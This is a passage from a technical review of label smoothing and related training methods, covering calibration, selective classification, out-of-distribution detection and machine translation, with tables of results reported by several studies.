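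(α/K) Σ_k (z_correct − z_k)

which pushes against every gap between the correct logit and a lower one, however small. The margin-based version replaces it with

λ Σ_k max(0, z_max − z_k − m)

where z_max is the largest logit, m is the permitted gap and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gaps smaller than m cost nothing, so the network can represent differences between plausible classes freely.

The appropriate logit margin depends on the number of classes. If all the wrong classes have equal logits, a gap of 6 between them and the correct class gives a confidence of 98% with ten classes but only 29% with 1,000. A margin that barely affects a ten-class network could make an ImageNet classifier severely underconfident.

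Label relaxation replaces the single smoothed target with a set of acceptable predictions. In *probly*, a software package and benchmark for measuring uncertainty, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) define this set as all predictions that give the wrong classes a total probability of at most α. With α = 0.1, any prediction that gives the labelled class at least 90% probability has zero loss. For any other prediction, the loss is the smallest KL divergence from any distribution in the set to that prediction.

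A prediction of 99% therefore incurs no loss under relaxation, whereas ordinary smoothing with ten classes would pull it down towards 91%. Relaxation also leaves the ratios between the wrong classes' probabilities alone, because the closest acceptable distribution divides its share among them in the same proportions as the prediction. For example, a network can keep assigning a BMW image a much higher probability of being an Audi than a carrot.

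In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026), Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues compared relaxation with smoothing on human preference data. They trained a model to predict which of two chatbot replies people found more helpful, then tested it on judgements about which reply was less harmful. When they tuned each method on helpfulness data, the ECE was 0.081 with hard labels, 0.073 with relaxation and 0.067 with smoothing. These differences are weak evidence about which loss is better, because the lowest error that smoothing or relaxation reached under this tuning was 48%. That is barely better than guessing, and a model that guesses can have a low ECE by keeping its confidence close to 50%.

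### Is the confidence more useful?

Hofman and colleagues' benchmark compares methods including smoothing, relaxation and temperature scaling by how useful their uncertainty estimates are for a task, rather than by ECE. One test used the uncertainty of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 to detect unfamiliar images, about which the networks should be less certain. Another test used a model's uncertainty to select which examples to label next, a process called active learning.

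The first two columns of the table give the percentage probability that an unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one. The similar images come from CIFAR-100, and the others include digits, textures and scenes. The last two columns give the average test accuracy over all rounds of active learning. "Letters" is a dataset of capital letters described by numerical measurements.

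| Method | Similar unfamiliar images | Other unfamiliar images | Active learning, letters | Active learning, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 87.2 | 91.2 | 95.9 | 81.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 87.4 | 91.9 | 94.6 | 80.0 |
| Label smoothing | 76.7 | 83.0 | 97.1 | 81.9 |
| Label relaxation | 80.6 | 87.5 | 74.4 | 81.4 |

Smoothing made unfamiliar images much harder to recognise. Hofman and colleagues fixed α at 0.1, five times the value Qin and colleagues found best for calibration on CIFAR-10, so a smaller factor might have done less damage. On ImageNet, smoothing made almost no difference (77.8% against 77.7% for similar images, and 77.7% against 77.9% for others). Those networks started from trained weights and received only 20 more passes through the data, so smoothing had less time to change them. Temperature scaling raised the two ImageNet figures to 78.8% and 80.3%.

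In active learning, models trained with smoothing had the highest average accuracy on both datasets. Examples were selected for labeling when the model gave their two most likely classes nearly equal probabilities. Smoothing may have improved this selection, or it may have made the models more accurate with the examples they already had. The benchmark does not separate these explanations because it does not test smoothing with randomly chosen examples.

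Temperature scaling cannot change which class a model predicts, so the temperature-scaled model's lower accuracy must come from the data it was trained on. Fitting the temperature uses labels that the model could otherwise have learned from. Rescaling can also change which examples look most uncertain.

### Corrupted images

Networks usually become more overconfident when images differ from the training data. Blur, noise or fog makes a network less accurate, but its confidence tends to fall by less. Researchers often test this with CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images altered by 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity.

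Three studies found that ECE was lower with smoothing on this dataset, by varying amounts. Hanselle and colleagues used only the middle severity, and the table shows their result with α tuned on clean images.

| Study | Network | Hard targets | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | ResNet-29 | 0.167 | 0.101 |
| Zhou and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 0.260 | 0.158 |
| Hanselle and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 0.159 | 0.140 |

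Smoothing reduced overconfidence on corrupted images but left much of it in place. The ECE with smoothing was still between 0.10 and 0.16, several times that of smoothed networks on clean images. Smoothing also did not make the networks more accurate on corrupted images. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the error rate was 35.4% with hard targets and 35.9% with smoothing.

Zhou and colleagues also tested their own method, MaxSup, which penalises the largest logit instead of the correct one. Its ECE was 0.145, slightly lower than the 0.158 for smoothing, but smoothing's own results varied by more than this across three set-ups. Smoothing had the better negative log-likelihood, at 1.48 against 1.77 for MaxSup. The paper's text gives somewhat different ECE figures from its table, 0.174 for smoothing and 0.148 for MaxSup, but the ranking is the same.

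The best α for clean images may be too small for corrupted ones. Suppose a network is 91% confident on both, but 96% accurate on clean images and 75% accurate on corrupted ones. It is underconfident by 5 points on the clean images and overconfident by 16 on the corrupted ones. More smoothing would reduce the overconfidence but increase the underconfidence.

Hanselle and colleagues' results fit this. Smoothing's ECE was 0.140 when they chose α on clean images, 0.113 when they chose it on types of corruption not in the test images, and 0.112 when they chose it on the same type. A developer therefore needs some altered images to tune on, but does not need to know exactly which corruption will occur. Mixup had a lower ECE than smoothing under all three tuning rules, at 0.107, 0.098 and 0.046. Combining several methods, tuned on other types of corruption, reduced the ECE to 0.024.

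A temperature fitted on clean images has the same problem as a smoothing factor tuned on them. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, Qin and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.182 with hard targets, 0.163 with smoothing and 0.140 with temperature scaling. On clean CIFAR-100 images, smoothing did better than temperature scaling, so neither method was consistently better.

Adaptive smoothing helped more on corrupted images than on clean ones. Its ECE was 0.064 on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 0.101 for ordinary smoothing, and 0.069 on corrupted ImageNet, compared with 0.081. Qin and colleagues suggest that easily attacked training images resemble outliers, so a network that learns to be less confident on them is also less confident on unusual images. An ensemble of five hard-target networks did about as well on CIFAR-10-C (0.065) and better on corrupted ImageNet (0.042), but it required training and running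 five networks instead of one.

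## Can a smoothed model still tell when it is wrong?

Label smoothing usually makes confidence a worse guide to which predictions are wrong, even when it makes the classifier more accurate. The harm is greatest among the most confident predictions, which a cautious system would act on. A correction after training can undo most of this harm. Results conflict on detecting images from classes outside the training set, and they depend largely on whether the detector uses the network's outputs or its features.

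### Risk and coverage

Selective classification means acting on a prediction only when the model's confidence reaches a chosen threshold, and rejecting it otherwise. A doctor can then read the scans that the software rejects, or a driver can take over from the car. Two numbers describe how well this works at a given threshold:

coverage = accepted predictions / all predictions

risk = wrong accepted predictions / accepted predictions

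If software accepts 600 of 1,000 scans and misclassifies 12 of those 600, its coverage is 60% and its risk is 2%. A higher threshold lowers coverage and should also lower risk. The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold, and a smaller area under it is better. At full coverage, the risk is the error rate. A developer with a risk limit, such as 1%, looks for the highest coverage that meets it on held-out examples.

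The usual score for this decision is the model's confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used it to find both misclassified examples and inputs unlike the training data. The paper also warned that confidence values are misleading in isolation. Selective classification uses only their order, so it works best when wrong predictions have lower confidence than right ones.

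A well-calibrated model can be as confident in its errors as in its correct predictions. Suppose a model makes ten predictions with 80% confidence each and gets eight right. Its ECE is 0, but a confidence threshold can only accept all ten predictions or reject them all. Now suppose another model is 99% confident in eight correct predictions and 90% confident in two wrong ones. A threshold of 95% rejects both errors, which gives a coverage of 80% with no risk, but the model's ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.188. Smoothing can therefore improve calibration by lowering confidence and still make errors harder to find.

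### Tests on ImageNet and street scenes

Zhu and colleagues noticed in 2022 that smoothing could worsen selective classification in convolutional networks, but they tried only one smoothing factor. Xia, Laurent and colleagues tested several factors on larger tasks in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025). They trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer from scratch on ImageNet and measured risk and coverage on 40,000 validation images. They also trained a DeepLabV3+ network to label every pixel in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and tested it on 5,000 pixels from each of 400 images. They changed only the smoothing factor α between runs, and left out Mixup and CutMix because those methods also alter the labels.

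Smoothing slightly lowered the risk when the system accepted nearly every image. As coverage fell, the risk of the smoothed networks soon exceeded that of the hard-target ones, and a larger α widened the gap. To keep the risk at 1%, a system using any of the smoothed ImageNet networks would have to reject almost every image, because even the network's most confident predictions contained too many errors.

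In one Cityscapes scene, both networks mistook part of the pavement for road. The hard-target network had fairly low confidence in these pixels, but they were among the smoothed network's most confident predictions. Some of the smoothed network's confident errors on ImageNet were less clear-cut, because the photographs could reasonably have had more than one label. The hard-target network also got these wrong, but with lower confidence relative to its other predictions.

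Smaller experiments gave similar results. Smoothing worsened the risk–coverage curve of a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 without making the network more accurate. It lowered the error rate of a text classifier on film reviews but increased the area under the risk–coverage curve. The harm was less pronounced on two tables of customer data, though Xia and colleagues warn that those curves are imprecise because there were so few errors to count.

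The finding may also explain why two large comparisons, in 2023 and 2024, found that some accurate public ImageNet models do badly at selective classification. The training code for many of those models, including EfficientNet, Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt, includes label smoothing. This overlap is only suggestive, because their training recipes also include many other techniques. Mixup, for example, can also harm selective classification.

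Xia and colleagues also tested the networks on images they had not learned well, by adding 50,889 sketches of the same classes to the 40,000 ImageNet photographs. They accepted the most confident tenth of all predictions. The table shows what the ResNet-50 accepted, and the last column gives the vision transformer's error rate on accepted sketches.

| α | Photographs accepted | Wrong | Sketches accepted | Wrong | Wrong sketches, transformer |
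|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard targets) | 7,940 | 1.2% | 1,148 | 6.4% | 6.3% |
| 0.1 | 7,422 | 2.3% | 1,666 | 17.8% | 11.9% |
| 0.2 | 6,808 | 3.3% | 2,280 | 24.1% | 13.9% |
| 0.3 | 6,726 | 3.8% | 2,362 | 27.4% | 20.0% |

With α = 0.3, the ResNet-50 accepted twice as many sketches as with hard targets and got a far larger share of those wrong. Accepted errors across photographs and sketches combined rose from 168 to 905, although smoothing had lowered the error rate at full coverage. A developer could not have used accuracy to find the threshold that would have kept these errors out.

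### Why likely errors lose the least confidence

For images that belong to class k with probability r_k, the ideal prediction under the smoothed loss is (1 − α)r_k + α/K, as described earlier. This lowers high probabilities but keeps them in the same order, so the harm to the ranking must come from images on which the network falls short of this ideal.

Xia and colleagues explain it by comparing the slopes of the two losses. Averaged over many such images, the slope with respect to logit k is

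hard targets: p_k − r_k

smoothed targets: p_k − (1 − α)r_k − α/K

Subtracting the first from the second leaves the effect of smoothing alone:

α(r_k − 1/K)

For the class that the network predicts, r_k is the probability that the prediction is right. Gradient descent moves each logit against its slope, so smoothing adds a downward push on the top logit of

α × (probability of being right − 1/K)

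Suppose a ten-class network is 90% confident on two groups of images, but gets 95% of one group right and 50% of the other. With α = 0.1, smoothing pushes down the top logit with a strength of 0.085 on the reliable group and 0.04 on the unreliable one. Correct predictions lose more confidence than likely errors, which is the opposite of what selective classification needs. The push is proportional to α, which is consistent with stronger smoothing doing more harm.

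The same pattern holds for a single labelled example. Smoothing pushes the labelled class's logit down and all the others slightly up, so it lowers the top logit only when the prediction is right.

This argument shows the direction of the effect but not its size. In the example, the ordinary loss already pushes down the unreliable group's top logit with a strength of 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, ten times what smoothing adds. If the network could respond fully to that push, the unjustified confidence would disappear with or without smoothing. The argument is also about training images, whereas the harm appears on new ones.

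Measurements on held-out images still support it. Xia and colleagues compared the top logits of right and wrong predictions that had the same confidence. In the ResNet-50 trained with hard targets, these logits were about equal. In the ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing, they were higher for wrong predictions. The difference was less obvious in the vision transformer and the street-scene network, but it was clear among their most confident predictions. The weaker effect on customer data is also consistent with it, because networks can model such simple data more evenly.

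Negative smoothing might be a remedy, because reversing the sign of α would reverse the push. Xia and colleagues tried to test this with the original code of Wei and colleagues, but training was too unstable.

### Repairing the ranking after training

Two predictions can have the same confidence and different top logits because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For example, a ten-class network might give one image logits of 8 and 6 for its two leading classes and another image 12 and 10, with 0 for all the other classes. Its confidence is about 88% on both. In a smoothed network, the image with the higher logits is more likely to be an error, so a score that uses the top logit can rank the two correctly.

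Logit normalisation does so. Cattelan and Silva proposed this version in 2024 as a step after training, unlike the training loss of the same name that Kornblith and colleagues tested. It replaces the confidence with a new score:

1. Subtract the average logit from every logit.
2. Raise the size of each result to the power p, add them up and take the p-th root of the sum.
3. Divide the largest result from step 1 by this number.

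With p = 5, the image with logits of 8 and 6 scores 0.969 and the one with 12 and 10 scores 0.945, so the system would reject the second one first. The score falls because the runner-up's logit is a larger fraction of the top logit, though the difference is still 2. Xia and colleagues prove more generally that adding the same amount to a set of positive logits that are not all equal always lowers the score while leaving the softmax probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the average would cancel a shift in all the logits, but in practice only the few highest vary much between images.

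Logit normalisation does not change the predicted class, so the network keeps its accuracy. On ImageNet and Cityscapes, it brought the risk–coverage curves of the smoothed networks close to those of the hard-target ones. It made little difference to the hard-target networks. Their top logits were similar for right and wrong predictions at the same confidence, so they gave no extra information about which predictions were wrong. This also explains why Cattelan and Silva found that the method helped only some public models. They advised developers to use ordinary confidence for the others.

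The developer needs labelled examples to choose p. Xia and colleagues tried whole numbers from 1 to 8 and kept the one with the smallest area under the risk–coverage curve, using 10,000 held-out images for ImageNet and 100 for Cityscapes. The fix is also incomplete, since a large misclassified region in one street scene kept its high confidence after normalisation, as it did in the hard-target network.

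### Penalising the largest logit instead

Zhou and colleagues try to remove the problem during training. They split the term that smoothing adds to the ordinary loss, α(z_correct − mean z), into two parts:

regularising part = (α/K) Σ (z_correct − z_k), over classes with z_k below z_correct

error-amplifying part = (α/K) Σ (z_correct − z_k), over classes with z_k above z_correct

When the prediction is right, no logit exceeds the correct one, so the second sum is empty. When the prediction is wrong, every term in that sum is negative, and the loss falls as the wrong logit rises further above the correct one. Training therefore pushes the model slightly towards greater confidence in its errors.

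Their remedy, Max Suppression or MaxSup, penalises the largest logit whichever class it belongs to:

MaxSup loss = H(q, p) + α(z_max − mean z)

This is identical to label smoothing when the prediction is correct, but when the prediction is wrong, it lowers the wrong top logit and slightly raises the correct one. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the effect on a wrong prediction is the same as training on targets of 1.01 for the correct class, −0.09 for the predicted class and 0.01 for each of the others.

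MaxSup takes no extra training time and gave higher accuracy than label smoothing on every network that Zhou and colleagues tested on ImageNet. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations.

| Network | Label smoothing | MaxSup |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.54 ± 0.15 | 69.96 ± 0.13 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.91 ± 0.11 | 77.69 ± 0.07 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37 ± 0.15 | 78.18 ± 0.12 |
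| MobileNetV2 | 71.61 ± 0.09 | 72.08 ± 0.17 |
| DeiT-Small | 76.08 ± 0.16 | 76.49 ± 0.12 |

The evidence that error amplification causes the difference is weaker. In the DeiT-Small runs that separate the parts of the loss, MaxSup reached 76.12%, only 0.21 points above ordinary smoothing, and repeated runs of the same network vary by about that much. The error-amplifying part on its own did worse than hard targets, but it had far more weight in that test than in ordinary smoothing. Zhou and colleagues divided the sum by the number of logits above the correct one instead of by the number of classes, K, which makes the term 1,000 times as strong on ImageNet when only one logit is above the correct one.

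The names of the two parts are also somewhat misleading. Suppose that α = 0.1 and only one of 1,000 classes has a higher logit than the correct class. Smoothing pushes the correct logit down with a strength of 0.0999, of which 0.0998 comes from the regularising part, so dropping the error-amplifying part would barely weaken that push. MaxSup changes much more, because it moves the whole push from the correct logit to the highest logit, which here belongs to a wrong class.

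This change is promising for selective classification. MaxSup pushes down the top logit with the same strength, α(1 − 1/K), whether the prediction is right or wrong, so it removes the imbalance that Xia and colleagues identified. However, Zhou and colleagues did not measure risk and coverage, and neither higher accuracy nor a lower ECE shows that the ranking of errors has improved. Logit normalisation is the better-supported fix until someone runs that test.

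### Images from unknown classes

A classifier trained only to recognise dogs and cats cannot correctly label a photograph of a lorry. Out-of-distribution detection aims to score such images lower than images from the training classes, so that the system can reject them. Researchers usually report the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing would give 50%.

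Detecting unknown classes and detecting errors are different tasks. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. The table compares three of the detectors: one that uses confidence, one that uses the distance to the most similar training features, and GRAM, which uses statistics of the features in many layers. Each figure is the probability, in percent, that the detector ranks a pair of images correctly.

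| Detector | Right over wrong predictions | Correctly classified over unknown images | Misclassified over unknown images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 84.8 | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.2 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| GRAM | 50.0 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

Confidence is the best of the three at finding errors, but it often fails to separate misclassified familiar images from unknown ones. GRAM separates unknown images from familiar ones equally well whether the familiar images are classified correctly or not, but it cannot find errors at all. In selective classification, Xia and colleagues found that energy, a score based on the size of the logits and popular for detecting unknown images, did much worse than confidence. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, a single ordinary network was highly competitive at selective classification on ImageNet, but ensembles clearly beat it at detecting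 very unfamiliar images.

Studies disagree about how label smoothing affects the detection of unknown classes. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that smoothing always made detection worse, even at the α with the lowest ECE, and that a larger α did more damage. The paper likens smoothing to distillation from a teacher that gives every training image a uniform prediction, as if the image came from an unknown class. The student learns to treat familiar images with some of the uncertainty it should reserve for unfamiliar ones. The large drop that Hofman and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this result, although they found almost no change on ImageNet.

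*Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports the opposite for a detector based on nearest neighbours. Smoothing draws the features of each class into a tight cluster, so an unknown image that falls between clusters is further from its neighbours than a familiar one. The paper also notes that softmax probabilities can look the same for an ambiguous familiar image and an image that belongs to no class, because they have to add up to 1. The two findings can both hold if smoothing makes the outputs a worse signal of unfamiliarity but makes distances between features more useful.

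The 2026 comparison by Krumpl and colleagues partly supports this. Across the networks it tested, detection improved as accuracy rose to about 76%, the level of a standard ResNet-50, then declined slightly as more elaborate training raised accuracy further. Detectors that rely on outputs or particular activation patterns declined more than those based on distances or feature statistics. The match between detector and network explained 21% of the variation in results, far more than the choice of either one alone. Smoothing was only one part of some of the training methods, so the study does not isolate its effect.

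### Smoothing each image differently

Open-set recognition combines both tasks, since the system has to classify images from known classes and reject the rest. It is hardest when the unknown classes closely resemble the known ones, as with two similar species of bird. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) adapts label smoothing to this problem.

Bahavan and colleagues study methods that first train the features and then fit a classifier to them. The loss for the features has one part that pulls each image towards its own class and another that spreads images apart. They show that smoothing affects only the pull. In methods with one reference point per class, smoothing shifts a share α(1 − 1/K) of the pull from the image's own class to the others. A fixed α weakens the pull towards the image's own class equally for every image, including those that lie close to the wrong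 class.

SmoothOperator sets the smoothing factor for each image from a margin u, the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct one:

α_image = 2α / (1 + e^(s·u))

where s controls how strongly the factor responds to the margin. With α = 0.2 and s = 3, an image that clearly belongs to its class (u = −0.9) gets a factor of 0.37, and a misclassified one (u = 0.5) gets 0.07. Ambiguous images therefore feel a stronger pull towards their own class.

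Qin and colleagues' adaptive smoothing did the reverse, usually giving the softest labels to images near a class boundary. They wanted to lower confidence on those images, whereas SmoothOperator is meant to move their features away from the boundary. SmoothOperator's final classifier trains on hard targets, so the smoothing never acts directly on the output layer.

The table shows how well confidence separated known from unknown classes under supervised contrastive learning, one of the four training methods. Each figure is the probability, in percent, that an image from a known class received higher confidence than one from an unknown class, with the standard deviation over three runs. "Hard" unknown classes resemble the known classes more closely than "easy" ones do.

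| Unknown classes | No smoothing | Fixed α | SmoothOperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, easy | 74.85 ± 0.87 | 76.65 ± 0.45 | 78.18 ± 0.62 |
| Birds, hard | 66.51 ± 1.18 | 68.76 ± 0.29 | 69.34 ± 0.98 |
| Aircraft, easy | 77.14 ± 1.06 | 80.28 ± 0.60 | 80.38 ± 0.75 |
| Aircraft, hard | 75.53 ± 0.72 | 74.82 ± 1.34 | 76.63 ± 1.58 |
| Cars, easy | 86.37 ± 0.80 | 88.49 ± 0.13 | 88.14 ± 0.59 |
| Cars, hard | 78.75 ± 0.82 | 78.70 ± 1.07 | 78.69 ± 0.90 |

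Fixed smoothing helped with all three sets of easy classes, even though the detector used confidence. This differs from the 2020 result and suggests that much of the harm arises when smoothing acts on the output layer. With hard classes, fixed smoothing helped only for birds. Tight clustering may remove the small details that distinguish a known aircraft from a similar unknown one, just as it makes features less useful for new classes in transfer learning.

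Adapting α to each image often improved results by less than one point, within the spread between runs, and it made some results worse. The headline gain of 4.7% reported by Bahavan and colleagues comes from the best case and is a relative improvement, from 64.5 to 67.5, in a measure that combines classification with rejection. They also note that their method only redistributes smoothing around the base value of α, so it can do little for a training method that works best with almost no smoothing.

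## Does it improve translation and speech recognition?

Label smoothing usually improves both. In translation, most reported gains are between 0.1 and 1.5 points of BLEU, the standard score for comparing a machine translation with a human one. In speech recognition, smoothing has removed 6% to 25% of errors. The gains tend to be larger when training data are scarce and smaller when the model already uses dropout. They also depend on how the system turns probabilities into sentences, and one such method fails badly with a smoothed model.

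### Producing a sentence one token at a time

A translation model is a classifier that runs once for every token it produces. Its input is the source sentence and the translation so far (the prefix), and its classes are the tokens in the vocabulary. The first Transformer for English-to-German translation had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. With that vocabulary and α = 0.1, the correct token has a target of 0.900003 and every other token has a target of 0.0000027. The loss is lowest when the correct token's logit is 12.7 higher than each of the others.

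During training, the prefix comes from a human translation, so it is always correct. When the model translates a new sentence, the prefix consists of tokens the model chose itself, so it may contain mistakes.

The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step, but this does not always lead to the most likely translation. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 60% and "A" 40%, and the best continuation has a probability of 30% after "The" and 90% after "A". Greedy decoding starts with "The" and reaches a probability of 0.18, although starting with "A" would give 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial translations, called the beam:

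1. Extend each partial translation in the beam by every possible next token.
2. Keep the extensions with the highest total probability, up to a fixed number, the beam size.
3. Repeat until the candidates reach an end-of-sentence token, then output the one with the best score, usually after an adjustment for length.

BLEU runs from 0 to 100. It counts how many sequences of one to four words a translation shares with a human one, and penalises translations that are too short. Perplexity measures the probabilities instead of the finished text:

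perplexity = e^(average of −ln p_correct)

A model that always split its probability evenly among five tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 5. Lower perplexity is better. Speech recognition is usually measured by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

### Better translations with worse perplexity

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the Transformer, compared three smoothing factors on English-to-German translation. The table gives results on held-out sentences.

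| α | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard targets) | 4.67 | 25.3 |
| 0.1 | 4.92 | 25.8 |
| 0.2 | 5.47 | 25.7 |

The paper explains that smoothing makes the model less certain, which hurts perplexity but improves accuracy and BLEU. Perplexity and BLEU can diverge because perplexity depends on the probability of the correct token, whereas BLEU depends on which tokens end up in the translation. If smoothing multiplied the probability of every correct token by 0.9, perplexity would rise from 4.67 to 5.19, but a correct token that had been well ahead of the others would still be the most probable.

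The measured perplexity of 4.92 is lower than the calculated 5.19, so smoothing must also have helped the model on some tokens. At α = 0.2, the same calculation gives 5.84, while the measured perplexity is 5.47. The model may have generalised better, or it may only have avoided near-zero probabilities for some correct tokens, which would have raised perplexity sharply.

A language model's perplexity can change greatly with little effect on speech recognition errors. *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate* (July 2026) used a separate language model to help a recogniser choose between possible transcripts, and divided the language model's logits by a range of temperatures. Perplexity varied from 34.1 to 135.1, but the word error rate stayed between 3.71% and 3.87%. The researchers adjusted the language model's weight for each temperature, which can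 cancel most of the change in the logits.

Perplexity is therefore a poor guide for choosing α. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Label Smoothing in Neural Machine Translation*, trained 79 Spanish-to-English models with different smoothing settings. Among the models with low perplexity on held-out sentences, BLEU on the test set ranged from 39.3 to 41.5. BLEU on the held-out sentences predicted test BLEU much better than perplexity did.

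### When the gain is large

Label smoothing improved the Transformer by 0.5 BLEU, less than dropout, which raised BLEU from 24.6 to 25.8. Their effects also overlap. The table compares the two methods on English-to-German translation, using results from Pereyra and colleagues and from *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2020).

| Study | Dropout | BLEU, hard targets | BLEU, smoothed |
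|---|---|---|---|
| Pereyra and colleagues | No | 21.24 | 22.42 |
| Pereyra and colleagues | Yes | 23.41 | 23.52 |
| Wang and colleagues | No | 23.03 | 24.51 |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | 27.52 | 27.65 |

Label smoothing added more than a point without dropout but only about a tenth of a point with it. In image classification, combining similar methods also gave less than the sum of their separate gains.

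The amount of training data seems to matter too. Gao and colleagues measured gains of 0.8 to 1.5 points for six language pairs with about 160,000 sentence pairs each, but only 0.4 points for English to German with 4.5 million. The comparison is imperfect because the model trained on the larger dataset was also larger. *Sentence-wise Smooth Regularization for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2018) reported a gain of only 0.32 points for German to English, from 31.88 to 32.20.

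*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) describes smoothing as particularly crucial when data are scarce. In its experiments on translated talks, models trained with smoothing sometimes got worse after further training with other losses and no smoothing. *FEA-SLT* (2026), a system that translates sign language from video, improved from 25.54 to 26.38 BLEU with smoothing at α = 0.1.

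Smoothing does not improve every measure of translation quality. In *DC-MBR*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) scored English-to-German translations with BLEURT, a neural network that rates a translation against a human one. With beam search, the score was 65.0 for hard targets and 64.2, 64.9 and 64.6 for smoothing with α = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The smoothed scores were all slightly lower, with no consistent trend as α increased.

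### Which tokens to smooth, and how much

Gao and colleagues tested which tokens to smooth, how strongly to smooth them, and where to move the probability. Most developers leave these settings at their usual values.

They first smoothed only some of the tokens in the training text. In one version they picked the tokens at random, and in another they started with those that were hardest for a separate language model to predict. Neither method was consistently better. In most settings, BLEU rose with the share of tokens smoothed, so they recommend smoothing all of them.

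To test the effect of smoothing strength, they raised α from 0 to 1 on two language pairs. BLEU had already improved at α = 0.1, stayed roughly level between 0.3 and 0.6, declined slowly up to 0.9 and fell to zero only as α approached 1. Translation still works with strong smoothing because the vocabulary is large. With 10,000 tokens and α = 0.9, the correct token has a target probability of only 0.10, but each wrong token has one of 0.00009. The correct token's target is still about 1,100 times as large as any other, so beam search can find it.

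The third choice concerns the distribution that receives the share α. Uniform smoothing gives the same amount to every token, however rare. Unigram smoothing distributes it by frequency:

target = (1 − α) × hard target + α × r_k

where r_k is the share of the training text made up of token k. If "the" makes up 5% of the text, unigram smoothing with α = 0.1 gives it a target of 0.005 wherever another token is correct, whereas a word that occurs once in a million tokens gets 0.0000001. The model is then pulled towards a sensible guess for someone who knows the language but has not seen the source sentence.

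The table gives the BLEU scores. Gao and colleagues found that smoothing all tokens with a unigram distribution and α = 0.3 was consistently among the best settings.

| Translation | Hard targets | Uniform, α = 0.1 | Best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 33.6 | 34.4 | 35.0 |
| Spanish to English | 39.3 | 40.8 | 41.5 |
| Italian to English | 31.2 | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Dutch to English | 36.5 | 37.5 | 38.0 |
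| Romanian to English | 37.0 | 38.5 | 39.0 |
| Russian to English | 22.3 | 23.4 | 23.9 |
| English to German | 28.0 | 28.4 | 29.0 |

The further gain of about half a point appears in every row. It may be slightly too high, since the settings were compared by BLEU on the test sets. The results also do not show how much of the gain comes from the unigram distribution and how much from the larger α. Pereyra and colleagues kept α at 0.1 for both distributions and found almost no difference in translation: 23.52 BLEU with uniform smoothing and 23.57 with unigram.

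Gao and colleagues tried more informative distributions, spreading the share α according to the predictions of a language model or another translation model. This greatly reduced perplexity on held-out sentences, but BLEU was no higher than with uniform or unigram smoothing. With the language model's predictions, BLEU also fell quickly as the beam size grew.

### Does better calibration explain the gain?

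Beam search compares translations by multiplying their token probabilities, so calibration could affect which one it chooses. If a model gives 99% probability to tokens that are right only 80% of the time, the search will probably discard the alternatives too early.

Müller and colleagues tested this explanation with an English-to-German Transformer. The ECE was 0.056 with hard targets and 0.019 with smoothing at α = 0.1. Temperature scaling with T = 1.13 reduced the hard-target model's ECE to 0.018. Rescaling also raised that model's BLEU slightly, but no temperature brought it up to the smoothed model's score, so calibration is not the whole explanation. Changing the temperature of the smoothed model made both its calibration and its BLEU worse.

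Calibration therefore explains only part of the gain. The rest presumably comes from differences in how the two models rank tokens, which temperature scaling cannot change. The hard-target model also had the better negative log-likelihood at every temperature, so temperature alone does not explain the difference in perplexity.

### Calibration during translation

Müller and colleagues measured calibration by giving the model correct prefixes from human translations. Wang and colleagues argue that this hides the main problem, because a model in use has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. They let the model translate freely and aligned each output with the human translation to find the smallest number of edits needed to turn one into the other. They counted a token as correct if it needed no edit.

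For English to German, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.4 percentage points with correct prefixes and 15.8 points during translation. Some of this increase may come from the scoring, which counts a valid synonym as an error if the human translator chose another word. To the extent that this happens, the model is more accurate and less overconfident than measured.

Tokens on which the models were overconfident were more often mistranslations or unnecessary additions, while those on which they were underconfident tended to occur where the translation left something out. Rare words and word fragments were more prone to both problems than common whole words.

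These opposite errors suggest that a single smoothing factor is too crude. Wang and colleagues propose graduated label smoothing, which works as follows:

1. Train a model with ordinary label smoothing.
2. Use it to estimate the confidence of each token in the training text.
3. Train a new model with α = 0.3 for tokens with confidence above 0.7, α = 0 for those below 0.3, and α = 0.1 for the rest.

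The table gives results for English to German. All three models used dropout, and the ECE is in percentage points.

| Training | ECE, beam size 10 | BLEU, beam size 10 | BLEU, beam size 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 20.75 | 27.52 | 26.93 |
| Label smoothing | 14.26 | 27.65 | 27.68 |
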